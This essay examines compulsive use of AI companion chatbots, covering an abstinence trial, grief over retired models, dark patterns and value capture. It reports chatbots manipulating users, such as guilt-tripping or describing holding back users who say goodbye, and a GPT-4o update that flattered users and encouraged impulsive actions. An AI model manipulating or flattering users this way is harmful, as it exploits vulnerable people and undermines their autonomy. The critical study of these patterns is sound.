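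A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Among the 500 people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had stayed off AI as asked. The two-week group was more likely to finish the study (86% compared with 74%), perhaps because its members could earn a bonus of $80 instead of $5.71.

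The table shows the differences between the groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that the two-week group scored higher.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Social support | +0.10 | – |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | – |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not significant) | – |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 (not significant) |
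| Feelings of competence | Not significant | +0.18 |
| Feelings of autonomy | Not significant | +0.18 |
| Self-reported time using AI | – | −0.43 |
| Problematic use | – | −0.12 (not significant) |

These effects are small. If loneliness is roughly normally distributed, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations means that a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In daily reports, the difference in time spent socialising between the groups grew over the two weeks. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked.

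The later results come from 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers also give a figure of 433, which seems to count only those who also completed the final survey. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the one-day group did, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. The break may have changed how people thought about their use more than how much they used AI.

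This trial studied AI use in general. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some of those who gave it up described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and these small exchanges may explain why they felt less lonely. Someone who gave up an AI companion would also lose a source of company, which might lead them to see more of their friends or leave them lonelier. Nobody appears to have run a similar trial with companions.

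The trial is also weak evidence about compulsion. It did not include people who were unwilling to give up ChatGPT for $40 a week. Nearly one in five of those who finished the two-week condition used AI when they were supposed to abstain, but the researchers counted a single message about an urgent work problem the same as a failed struggle to stay away.

One result suggests that long use matters. When people stopped, loneliness fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but how much time they spent on AI each day made no difference. Perhaps long-time users had gradually stopped asking other people for help. But people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

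### When a company ends the relationship

Companion users sometimes have no choice about stopping. In 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) describes how companions that had been willing sexual partners suddenly answered "let's change the subject". About half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their chatbots. Users could still talk to a companion with the same name and face, but it no longer behaved like the one they knew. The researchers call this identity discontinuity and propose that it explains why the change affected users' mental health.

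OpenAI caused a similar reaction in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the protests were so strong that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to GPT-4o in February, and users again campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o.

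Many users wrote as if someone had died. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a person whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another user was in "full grief mode" and wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English reactions. In it, a Japanese user reports crying all morning, but an English-speaking user makes an ordinary product complaint, that the new model "struggles with reasoning".

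The campaign was about more than grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 15% covered people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share covered OpenAI's response and whether to trust the company. Another 11% covered the campaign itself, and 10% covered users' rights and AI governance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests treating the campaign as grief driven by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This seems too simple, since people can grieve for a model and also be right that its replacement serves them less well.

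When an app shuts down, users lose their companion permanently unless they can rebuild it elsewhere. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how people in five companion forums described such endings and other losses. Their experiences varied with whether they thought of the companion as separate from the software, whether the loss seemed final and who had caused it. The researchers draw on ambiguous loss, psychologists' term for a loss without a clear ending, such as when a relative goes missing. The term fits the Replika update especially well because users had lost the companion they knew but could still talk to it every day. The researchers found no major platform that had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

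### Grief or withdrawal?

Someone who can't sleep or concentrate after losing a companion may be grieving or going through something like withdrawal from a compulsion. A forum post often fits either description. One participant in Chandra and colleagues' experiment cried when saying goodbye to ChatGPT and expected to miss it deeply, although their group as a whole had not become more dependent than the comparison group.

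Withdrawal and grief differ in whether a substitute helps. A person in withdrawal misses the activity, so another chatbot that is equally good company should bring relief. It should not relieve grief, which is for someone in particular. The user who lost Rui could still talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked, which makes grief the better explanation. This test can mislead if the substitute is worse, because a smoker given weaker cigarettes would also be dissatisfied.

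People's attitude to their own longing is probably a better guide. Piotr would like his urge to open the app to go away. In Frankfurt's terms, he does not want to be moved by his desire. Someone in mourning usually wants the pain to ease, but they don't want to stop caring about the person they lost, so they don't object to being moved by their longing. Denise's panic when ChatGPT is down for an evening isn't grief either, because she knows it will be back.

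A sense of duty can also keep people from leaving. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who had struggled with whether to leave and wrote, "My AI was real to me." They also point out that a companion may last indefinitely, so the relationship has no natural end. A person may stay because leaving would feel like abandoning someone. If they think on reflection that they owe the companion their loyalty, they are acting on their own values, even if they look compulsive to others and are mistaken about what a chatbot needs.

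Researchers could test these explanations by asking willing users to go without their companion for a week, with a guarantee that it would be there when they came back. Distress during that week would be hard to describe as grief. Researchers could also offer some participants, chosen at random, a different character of similar quality to see whether it helped. Each day, they could ask everyone how strong the urge to talk was and whether they wished the urge would go away.

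Forced endings could also provide evidence. After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI could have used its records to check whether the people who had protested used ChatGPT less while the model was gone, and whether they returned to their old habits afterwards. To learn whether people approved of those habits, researchers would also have to ask them, before an ending, whether they had been trying to cut down, because someone who has just lost a companion may remember the relationship as happier than it was.

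## Which design choices keep people talking?

When a chatbot answers a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say, people stay over a minute longer on average, although they don't expect to enjoy the conversation more. Companies also add features to bring people back, such as rewards for logging in every day. Training can produce other traits that keep people talking, such as flattery, without anyone planning them. People also stay because a companion is patient, available at any hour and willing to play any part, which are good reasons to use one. A conversation alone often doesn't show which of these kept someone talking, or whether a company intended it.

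### Replies to a goodbye

Piotr's late nights begin when he tries to say goodnight. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied this moment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three collections, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. For each app, they had the language model GPT-4o write a user's side of 200 short conversations. After four exchanges they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59.0% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57.0% from Talkie, 31.0% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from the sixth app,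 Flourish, which offers support with well-being. The researchers report an average of 37.4%, which excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the average to 31.2%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), and others suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). The rest demanded an answer, mentioned something the user would miss by leaving, described physically holding the user back, or continued the conversation as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

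To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the experiment. Each person then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. The person could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

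| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 (not significant) |
| Physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
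| Leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 (not significant) |
| Leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. But the paper's best-known result, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, and people sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The most effective message kept people about 82 seconds longer. People also spent some of the extra time trying to leave. In 75.4% of the 250 conversations examined in which the person replied to a manipulative message, they repeated that they were going. Many were polite about it, including one person who offered to talk again after eight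 in the evening when the chatbot had just described grabbing them by the arm.

After the conversation, people rated how curious, angry and guilty they felt when they read the chatbot's reply, and how much enjoyment they expected. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). Anger helped explain the extra messages in all five groups, but not the extra time, because angry people tended to write a short complaint and leave. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one. After the longer conversation, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57.

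This briefly resembles wanting without liking, but curiosity about a withheld remark normally ends when the remark arrives, whereas the wanting that Robinson and Berridge describe comes back for years. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, so the messages did not override a wish of their own, as a similar message might override Piotr's wish to sleep. Finding out whether such messages lead to a habit over months would take a much longer study.

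The tactics carry different risks for a company. Claims of hurt and descriptions of restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit, while the hint kept people longest and had no such effect. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That doesn't quite match his own data, in which readers rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but weren't put off by it. Noticing may still offer some protection. According to De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they see an intent to manipulate them.

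De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the companies planned these replies, which could have come from developers' instructions, from training or from something nobody intended. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may grab the user's arm because the role calls for it. Flourish produced no such replies, which shows that a companion can let people go without them, but not that the other companies chose to include them.

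### Features that someone chose

Fixed text in an app is better evidence of intent, because it wasn't generated on the spot by a language model. When someone starts to delete a Character.AI account, a message warns them that they will lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". Shen and colleagues reproduce the message and paraphrase a user who found the word "we" manipulative and thought it would upset children at the last moment. A warning that deletion is permanent is useful, but the company could have given it without mentioning love. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the message changes anyone's mind. Someone who only removes the app from their phone, as Piotr does, probably never sees it, and the character is still there when they reinstall.

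404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* describes a cruder example, in which an app called Cute AI shows users a plea to stay and two buttons, "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

Dark patterns are interface choices that steer people against their own interests. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) identifies 37 that could apply to chatbots, drawn from research on games, shops and social media. Replika, for example, gives people who log in on consecutive days rewards they can spend on clothes or furniture for their companion. It also sent one user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid account to view. These choices are plainly commercial, but Joshi and colleagues mostly describe how each pattern could affect people and did not measure whether it does. They also say they have no evidence that companies target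 users at vulnerable moments, although the technology would allow it.

An earlier catalogue by Shen and Yoon concentrates on addiction. As Iyer recounts, they examined the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI, and found four patterns:

- Replies vary unpredictably, which Shen and Yoon compare to the payouts of a slot machine.
- Replies appear word by word on five of the chatbots and fade in on two, which may work as a cue that a reward is coming.
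- Some companions start conversations themselves and notify the user by email.
- Replies are empathetic and tend to agree with the user.

Of the features Shen and Yoon list, only notifications were clearly added to bring people back. Language models vary their replies even if no one intends the variation to keep people talking, and showing words as the model produces them also spares people a wait. Shen and Yoon linked what they saw on the screen to earlier research on dopamine, but they did not measure dopamine or behaviour in chatbot users, so their list is better read as a set of possible causes.

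### How training on approval leads to flattery

Agreeableness needs a different explanation, because a company can produce it while trying to make a chatbot more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, it writes replies to many prompts. A scoring system rates each reply on signals such as whether it is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

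Suppose someone writes that a friend forgot their birthday and that they want to cut her off. A candid reply asks whether the friend might have had a reason. A flattering one agrees that the user deserves better friends. If q is a reply's score for quality and a is its score for users' approval, the total might be

R = w₁q + w₂a,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the company gives to each. Say the candid reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, but they show how a change in weights can reverse what the training rewards, even if everyone involved still wants good advice. Over many thousands of prompts, a slight advantage for flattery can become a habit.

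Users also rate replies too soon to judge a companion well. They press thumbs-up just after reading a reply, when being agreed with feels good, and are unlikely to change the rating if they lose the friend a month later. Piotr might approve of every reply he gets at one in the morning and regret the whole conversation at seven. Immediate ratings also favour warmth, since in Kirk and colleagues' trial the warm chatbot's advantage was largest after the first session.

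### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI says it had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats also made the problem worse in some cases.

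The company had several chances to catch this. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's checks before release included no specific test for sycophancy. It had also run A/B tests, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The results were good, and OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

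The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI says the people who tried the model seemed to like it. Both accounts may be true, since the tests measured ratings as well as usage. But people can keep coming back to a product without liking it more, so a company that treats the two as the same can't tell whether an update has improved its product or only made it harder to stop using.

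The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further and says that OpenAI optimised the chatbot to boost interaction. The company's own account supports the narrower claim that it trained on users' approval, looked at usage, and let good results outweigh a warning from its staff. This is evidence that OpenAI judged poorly and gave weight to users' reactions, but not that it planned to make people dependent.

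OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to delay it. The promise does not cover every chatbot behavior that prolongs a conversation. A year later, Joshi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT and Claude often end replies with a question or a suggestion, and that ChatGPT had recently begun to add teasers, which offer to reveal something if the user asks. The teasers resemble the hint that was so effective at keeping people talking in the farewell experiments, but nobody has shown that OpenAI added them to prolong conversations.

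In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar routine in interviews and in the chat histories of 85 teenagers and young adults who used ChatGPT. The chatbot praises the request, answers it, and then offers to do more, such as suggesting further ways to cook potatoes. Flattery was also still common, though complete chat histories will include conversations from before OpenAI's changes. The problem is wider than one company's update, since Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose across models released from 2023 to 2025.

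### What people come for

People also stay with companions because they get something they value. Muldoon and Parke (2025) severely criticize the industry in *Cruel companionship*, but they note thousands of positive reviews that praise companions for being non-judgmental, emotionally stable and available around the clock. They add that companions appeal most where public mental health services and community life have declined. Some people who turn to a companion late at night may have no better option at that hour.

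Shen and colleagues found similar attractions among people who called themselves addicted. They describe an "AI genie" that lets people get exactly what they ask for with little effort. Roleplayers most often mentioned interacting with characters or celebrities they admired (30 entries), and people attached to a companion most often mentioned the close relationship itself (33). Among design features, roleplayers mentioned customisation most (22), while those attached to a companion mentioned its agreeableness (13) slightly more often than emotional manipulation (11). One person said a chatbot had helped them work through trauma and seek medical help. Another valued being unable to hurt it, disappoint it or say the wrong thing. A companion that pleads not to be abandoned removes that relief, so a feature that keeps some people talking can make the product worse for others.

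The methods that helped people cut down also suggest what had attracted them. In 19 entries, roleplayers had tried hobbies or other outlets, such as writing, drawing or gaming, and in 18 of these they said it helped. Seven people had tried spending more time with others, which helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three roleplayers. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that many roleplayers had wanted a story and the people attached to a companion had wanted company.

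A feature that people value can still lead to compulsive use. Hana loves that a character will continue her serial at any hour, but the same availability keeps Piotr awake. A company could remove the streaks and the pleading without taking anything from Hana, but if it closed the service at midnight, she would lose something she endorses. Manipulative features are therefore easier to object to, even if ordinary usefulness accounts for more of the hours people spend talking.

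### How companies earn money from conversation

Muldoon and Parke argue that companion companies face an "engagement–wellbeing paradox". The companies sell relief from loneliness, but a customer who is no longer lonely may cancel, so they can profit by prolonging loneliness. Muldoon and Parke accept that users' and companies' interests partly overlap, since people also cancel services that do nothing for them. They describe the companies' incentives but do not measure whether companies act on them.

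A company's incentive to keep people talking depends on how it charges. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra hour of conversation uses computing power and earns nothing unless it makes the person more likely to renew. If the company sells advertising, longer conversations give it more chances to show ads. If it limits free messages, a long conversation can push someone into paying. One of Hiniker and colleagues' interviewees described companions that started quarrels and said that "when we argue, the free conversation limit gets used up really quickly". Another user complained to ChatGPT that it was seducing them into thinking about paying for it again. Hiniker and colleagues suggest how a company could make money from each pattern they describe, but this doesn't prove that any company acted on that motive.

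The farewell study gives only weak support to the idea that advertising makes companions more manipulative. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but Chai also carried them and had the lowest rate of the five apps that gave any such replies. Flourish, the only app that gave none, was also the only one without paid extras. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from the apps' other differences.

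OpenAI makes the opposite case in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It says its goal is not to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about how long they spend than whether they leave having done what they came for. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The company argues that its interests match its users' because people will subscribe if ChatGPT helps them.

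This is a reasonable argument about someone who uses ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet. It is weaker for companions, because people who can't stop also return every day. Piotr, Hana and Denise would all count as successes by this measure. The argument also relied on subscriptions, but OpenAI has since announced advertising in the free version of ChatGPT, according to Joshi and colleagues. Investors add to the pressure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI needs billions of dollars and has to justify a very high valuation.

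### Do the safeguards work?

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing reminders during long sessions. One reads "is this a good time for a break?", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's New 'Break Reminders' Aim to Protect Users from ChatGPT Overdependence*. Joshi and colleagues object to the design of the version OpenAI published, in which "keep chatting" is a large black button and the option to stop is small plain text that reads "This was helpful". They count the reminder itself as a dark pattern. That seems harsh for a message that interrupts people to suggest stopping, but OpenAI could easily have made the option to stop the more prominent one.

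OpenAI does not appear to have published evidence that people leave sooner when they see the reminder, or are glad that they did. The reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but Piotr knows it is one in the morning, so he would learn nothing from it. Breaks may also have another benefit, since OpenAI has acknowledged, in a statement quoted by 404 Media, that parts of a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer.

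Character.AI took a much stronger step in November 2025, when it stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This ends such conversations on its service for teenagers it correctly identifies as under 18, but it is less clear whether they then stop or go elsewhere. In posts written before the ban, Namvarpour and colleagues found teenagers who had left Character.AI and tried similar apps. One complained about having to leave behind the character they cared about most. A ban on one service may therefore be both more effective and more painful for teenagers attached to a particular character than for those who would enjoy any roleplay.

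In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let parents set hours when a teenager can't use it. These could protect sleep, but only in families that turn them on. They also limit only time, and a teenager who relied on ChatGPT as Denise does might use it for just 20 minutes a day yet be distressed whenever it was blocked.

The clearest sign that a company can weaken a chatbot's pull on users comes from changes to the model itself. In *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, varunprajan quotes the New York Times as reporting that OpenAI made ChatGPT safer and that this led to "less usage". If so, some of the earlier use depended on the traits that OpenAI removed. The fall in usage doesn't show whether the people who cut back were relieved or missed a chatbot they had liked.

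## Is compulsive companion use a case of value capture?

Compulsive use of a companion is usually not value capture. Someone who wants to stop but is unable to still has their own values and is failing to act on them. In value capture, the person's values change, so they may feel that nothing is wrong. A user can have either problem without the other. Value capture is probably harder to detect, because people who have undergone it will sincerely say they approve of their use.

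Nobody appears to have applied the concept of value capture to AI companions in print, though philosophers have worked on related questions. In a paper on how AI threatens people's "valuing practices", Jordan MacKenzie argues that people can be right to object when AI takes over creative and caring activities (linked in Weinberg's *Mini-Heap*, 2026). Value capture is a narrower idea, and whether it fits companion users depends on the details of its definition.

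### Nguyen's three conditions

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Value Capture*, gives three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or not yet fully formed.
2. They are immersed in a larger setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

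Nguyen's opening example is a long European holiday that a relative of his took with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't give them enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was just clearer than their other concerns, and they had no similar device for tracking art or friendship.

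His other main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often read about a school's mission, talked to people or visited. Some schools trained corporate lawyers and others trained activists, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the "best" school and used the ranking to identify it. Nguyen regards this as a clear case of capture. He is more cautious about the schools, because those that fell in the ranking lost donations and applicants. Their administrators may have pursued a higher rank because of that pressure, while still holding the same views about what makes a good legal education.

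Value capture can be more or less deep. In wholesale capture, the outside value replaces the person's own. Someone enters a profession for the joy of it, ends up caring only about the money, and would say so if asked. Application capture, which Nguyen suspects is just as common, is less obvious because the person describes her values as she always did but applies them using an outside measure. An academic may still say, and believe, that she values truth and understanding, but she judges an article's success by how often others have cited it, and she makes her next article more like the ones that did well.

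A person can use a simple measure without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel less clumsy and broken after too much time at a laptop. That goal is hard to act on in a busy day, so he picks a step count as a target. After a few months he asks whether the steps have made him happier and whether his body works better, and he keeps, changes or drops the target accordingly. Unlike the academic, he checks the measure against what he wanted it for, which Nguyen calls the controlled use of a proxy. This use can turn into capture without anyone noticing. Many people have told Nguyen that they put on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

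Consent doesn't rule out capture either. People buy Fitbits because they expect the numbers to motivate them. Nguyen compares this to accepting a software licence, because the customer consents only to the device as a whole and can't change how it counts a step. He doesn't claim that capture is always wrong. When countries need to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate their populations, a precise, shared target may be worth using despite what it leaves out.

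### Why values need tailoring

Nguyen's case against value capture depends on the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their values. According to Millgram, people try out a goal and notice how their life goes while they pursue it. Interest and enjoyment suggest that the goal fits them, while boredom and listlessness suggest that it doesn't. Nguyen writes that when he took up rock climbing, he adopted the sport's usual goal of moving up a scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them as delicately as he could, and he came home rested and happy. Someone who adopts a standard goal and never adjusts it misses this kind of improvement.

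Institutions have a reason to prevent such adjustments. In an example Nguyen borrows from the historian Theodore Porter, the English once measured land in hides, each enough to support an average family. A hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one on poor soil, so only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres, although a family would learn more about its prospects from the number of hides. Step counts and rankings are standardised in the same way, which makes them useful to large organisations but a bad fit for individual lives.

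Nguyen argues that people's lives tend to go better when they live by values they have adjusted to their own circumstances. He thinks that choosing one's own values may also be good in itself, but he doesn't rely on that. Because his argument is about results, a contented user's happiness is relevant evidence.

### Piotr still wants to sleep

Piotr, who has twice deleted and reinstalled his companion app, does not clearly meet Nguyen's third condition. The companion strongly influences what he does at one in the morning, but not what he thinks he should do. Whenever he reasons about his evenings, he concludes that he should be asleep, which is why he keeps deleting the app.

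In application capture, people use the outside standard to judge how things are going, as the academic does when she is pleased that her citations have risen. Piotr still judges the night by his own standard, and he is unhappy that he failed to meet it by staying up talking again. This answers the objection that his stated wish to sleep proves little because application capture also appears in what people do rather than in what they say.

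The difference affects what kind of help would work. If Piotr could set the app in the morning, when he is thinking clearly, to lock at midnight, that might solve much of his problem. The lock would be useless to someone whose idea of a good evening had changed, because that person would never set it.

Piotr's values could still change later. Repeatedly breaking a resolution is unpleasant, and he could end that by giving the resolution up. After a third failed deletion, he might decide that sleep is overrated and that the late conversations are the best part of his day. He would then be closer to Frankfurt's willing addict than to the unwilling one, and a survey would no longer count his use as compulsive. Even this might not be value capture, because if he changed his mind only because he was tired of failing, he would have lowered his own standard without adopting anyone else's.

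### Yusuf and his streak

Yusuf, a second invented user, moved to a new city and began talking to a companion to practise small talk. The app rewards him for logging in on consecutive days, and he has logged in for 212 days in a row. Most nights he opens it just before midnight, types two lines and closes it. He doesn't crave the conversation, and he uses the app for less than five minutes a day. Whether this is value capture depends on what the streak means to him.

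| Yusuf's relation to the streak | How he judges whether the app is worthwhile | What he does if a party would end the streak |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled use of a proxy | Asks himself every few weeks whether he finds it easier to talk to people | Stays at the party |
| Application capture | Says he wants to be at ease with people, but treats the long streak as proof that he is making progress | Leaves early to log in |
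| Wholesale capture | Says that a long streak is what he wants from the app | Leaves early to log in |

In the last two rows, Yusuf is much like John and Shelley. His streak is a number that comes from outside him, and he can't change what counts towards it. Software can easily count the days someone logs in, but not the conversations that made them braver at work. Nguyen joked that there was no FriendBit, but a relationship level on a companion app is close to one.

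Some companion apps have features like these. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, tested five popular apps by following a script that ran from creating an account to cancelling a paid subscription. They found that levels and other game-like features were common. Linky gives users new tasks every day and has a game centre with slot-machine games. Nomi has no levels, games or shops, so a company can evidently sell a companion without them. Replika's login rewards work much like Yusuf's streak. Outside the West, *Gamifying Intimacy* describes XingYe, a companion app that combines game-like intimacy with a trade in AI characters.

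These studies show what the apps contain, but not how much users care about it. Many users presumably see their level as they see the mileage on their car, without caring much about it. Others may log in only for the reward, in which case they are responding to an incentive, like a law student who cares about rankings only because employers do. Measures of time spent would not identify people like Yusuf. Researchers would have to ask whether users give up things they value more in order to protect a streak, and nobody appears to have done so.

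### Carol's idea of a friend

Carol, the third case, has talked to a companion most days for a year and a half. It is always available, remembers what she has told it and takes her side. She enjoys it, and she easily goes without it on holiday. She used to think a good friend turned up when needed and told her when she was wrong. Now she thinks a good friend answers at once and never makes her feel bad. By this standard her sister, who takes a day to reply and then argues, is not much of a friend, and Carol has stopped calling her.

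Carol's use is not compulsive, because she has no wish to reduce it. But a simplified idea of friendship, which she seems to have picked up from a product, now dominates her thinking about the people in her life. Her contentment does not count against value capture. Nguyen says that captured people can be wholehearted and energetic, like a capitalist who cares only about money. Unlike Piotr, they have no inner conflict, because their values have become simpler.

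Nguyen's second condition also requires the value to be presented explicitly, which is harder to satisfy. A step count gives the wearer an exact target, but no companion app publishes a definition of friendship. Companies do describe what they are selling, however. Rauh and colleagues quote HiWaifu's app store description, which offers a "Friend, Romantic Partner, Virtual Wife, or Loving Boyfriend". A person who accepts that description and then receives constant agreement from the companion could learn to expect constant agreement from friends in general. Because this presents a value less explicitly than a score does, a strict reader of Nguyen could reasonably conclude that Carol's values have changed in some way other than value capture.

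Carol's case may also be one of application capture. If an interviewer asked her what makes a good friend, she might still mention honesty and loyalty, because she has always said so. The interviewer would discover the change only by asking about particular people and hearing that Carol judges her sister by how quickly and pleasantly her sister replies.

Some evidence suggests that use can move people in Carol's direction. In the trials described earlier, Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots raised demand for AI companionship, and Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic one left people less satisfied with their real-world interactions. But neither result shows that anyone's idea of friendship had changed. People can choose the easier option more often without thinking less of the harder one, as when they order a takeaway after work instead of cooking.

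*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) describes some users who began out of curiosity or for a practical purpose and later came to value the companion as a relationship. They may have discovered something new to value rather than simplified their values, as a person might join a choir to improve their breathing and come to love the singing. Other users found the companion less rewarding once it had served its purpose.

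Some users clearly keep a fuller idea of relationships. Data & Society's *Social Snacks* quotes Trevor, who was looking for a girlfriend and created one with ChatGPT. He joked that twenty dollars was a good price for "a diet girlfriend". The joke only works if he still thinks a real girlfriend is better. In Manoli and colleagues' interviews, all the ChatGPT users mentioned situations in which they needed the experience of a human with a body. One Replika user wanted to keep the "right to turn Replika off". That is weaker evidence against capture than Trevor's joke, because Carol can also turn her companion off but may have lost the standard by which she would judge whether to do it.

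Namvarpour and colleagues offer another reason for doubt. They conclude from teenagers' posts that a relationship with a companion is a distinct kind of relationship and not simply a replacement for friendship, therapy or romance. Someone who sees it that way can enjoy constant agreement from a chatbot without expecting it from a sister, so Carol's problem arises only if she holds both to the same standard.

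### Can something so personal capture anyone?

Nguyen says that in value capture people buy their values off the rack, but a companion hardly seems an off-the-rack product. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) finds that chatbot users have much more control over the story than people reading novels or playing video games. One user, 28-year-old Ayrin, turned ChatGPT into a boyfriend called Leo. She chose his personality and told him about her life and her fantasies, and the chatbot added details, including two other lovers. According to the paper, developers decide only the basic outline of a chatbot's personality and the limits on what it may discuss. Namvarpour and colleagues similarly found users who wrote biographies for their companions, corrected what the companions had forgotten, and copied old conversations across when the memory failed.

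But people can tailor a companion without tailoring the value they take from it. Carol chose her companion's name, voice and history, but not its constant availability or habit of agreeing, which many other companions share. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user it missed them because they did not write yesterday. The message may be full of personal details, but it rests on the assumption that people who care about each other write every day, and the same assumption could appear in thousands of other people's chats.

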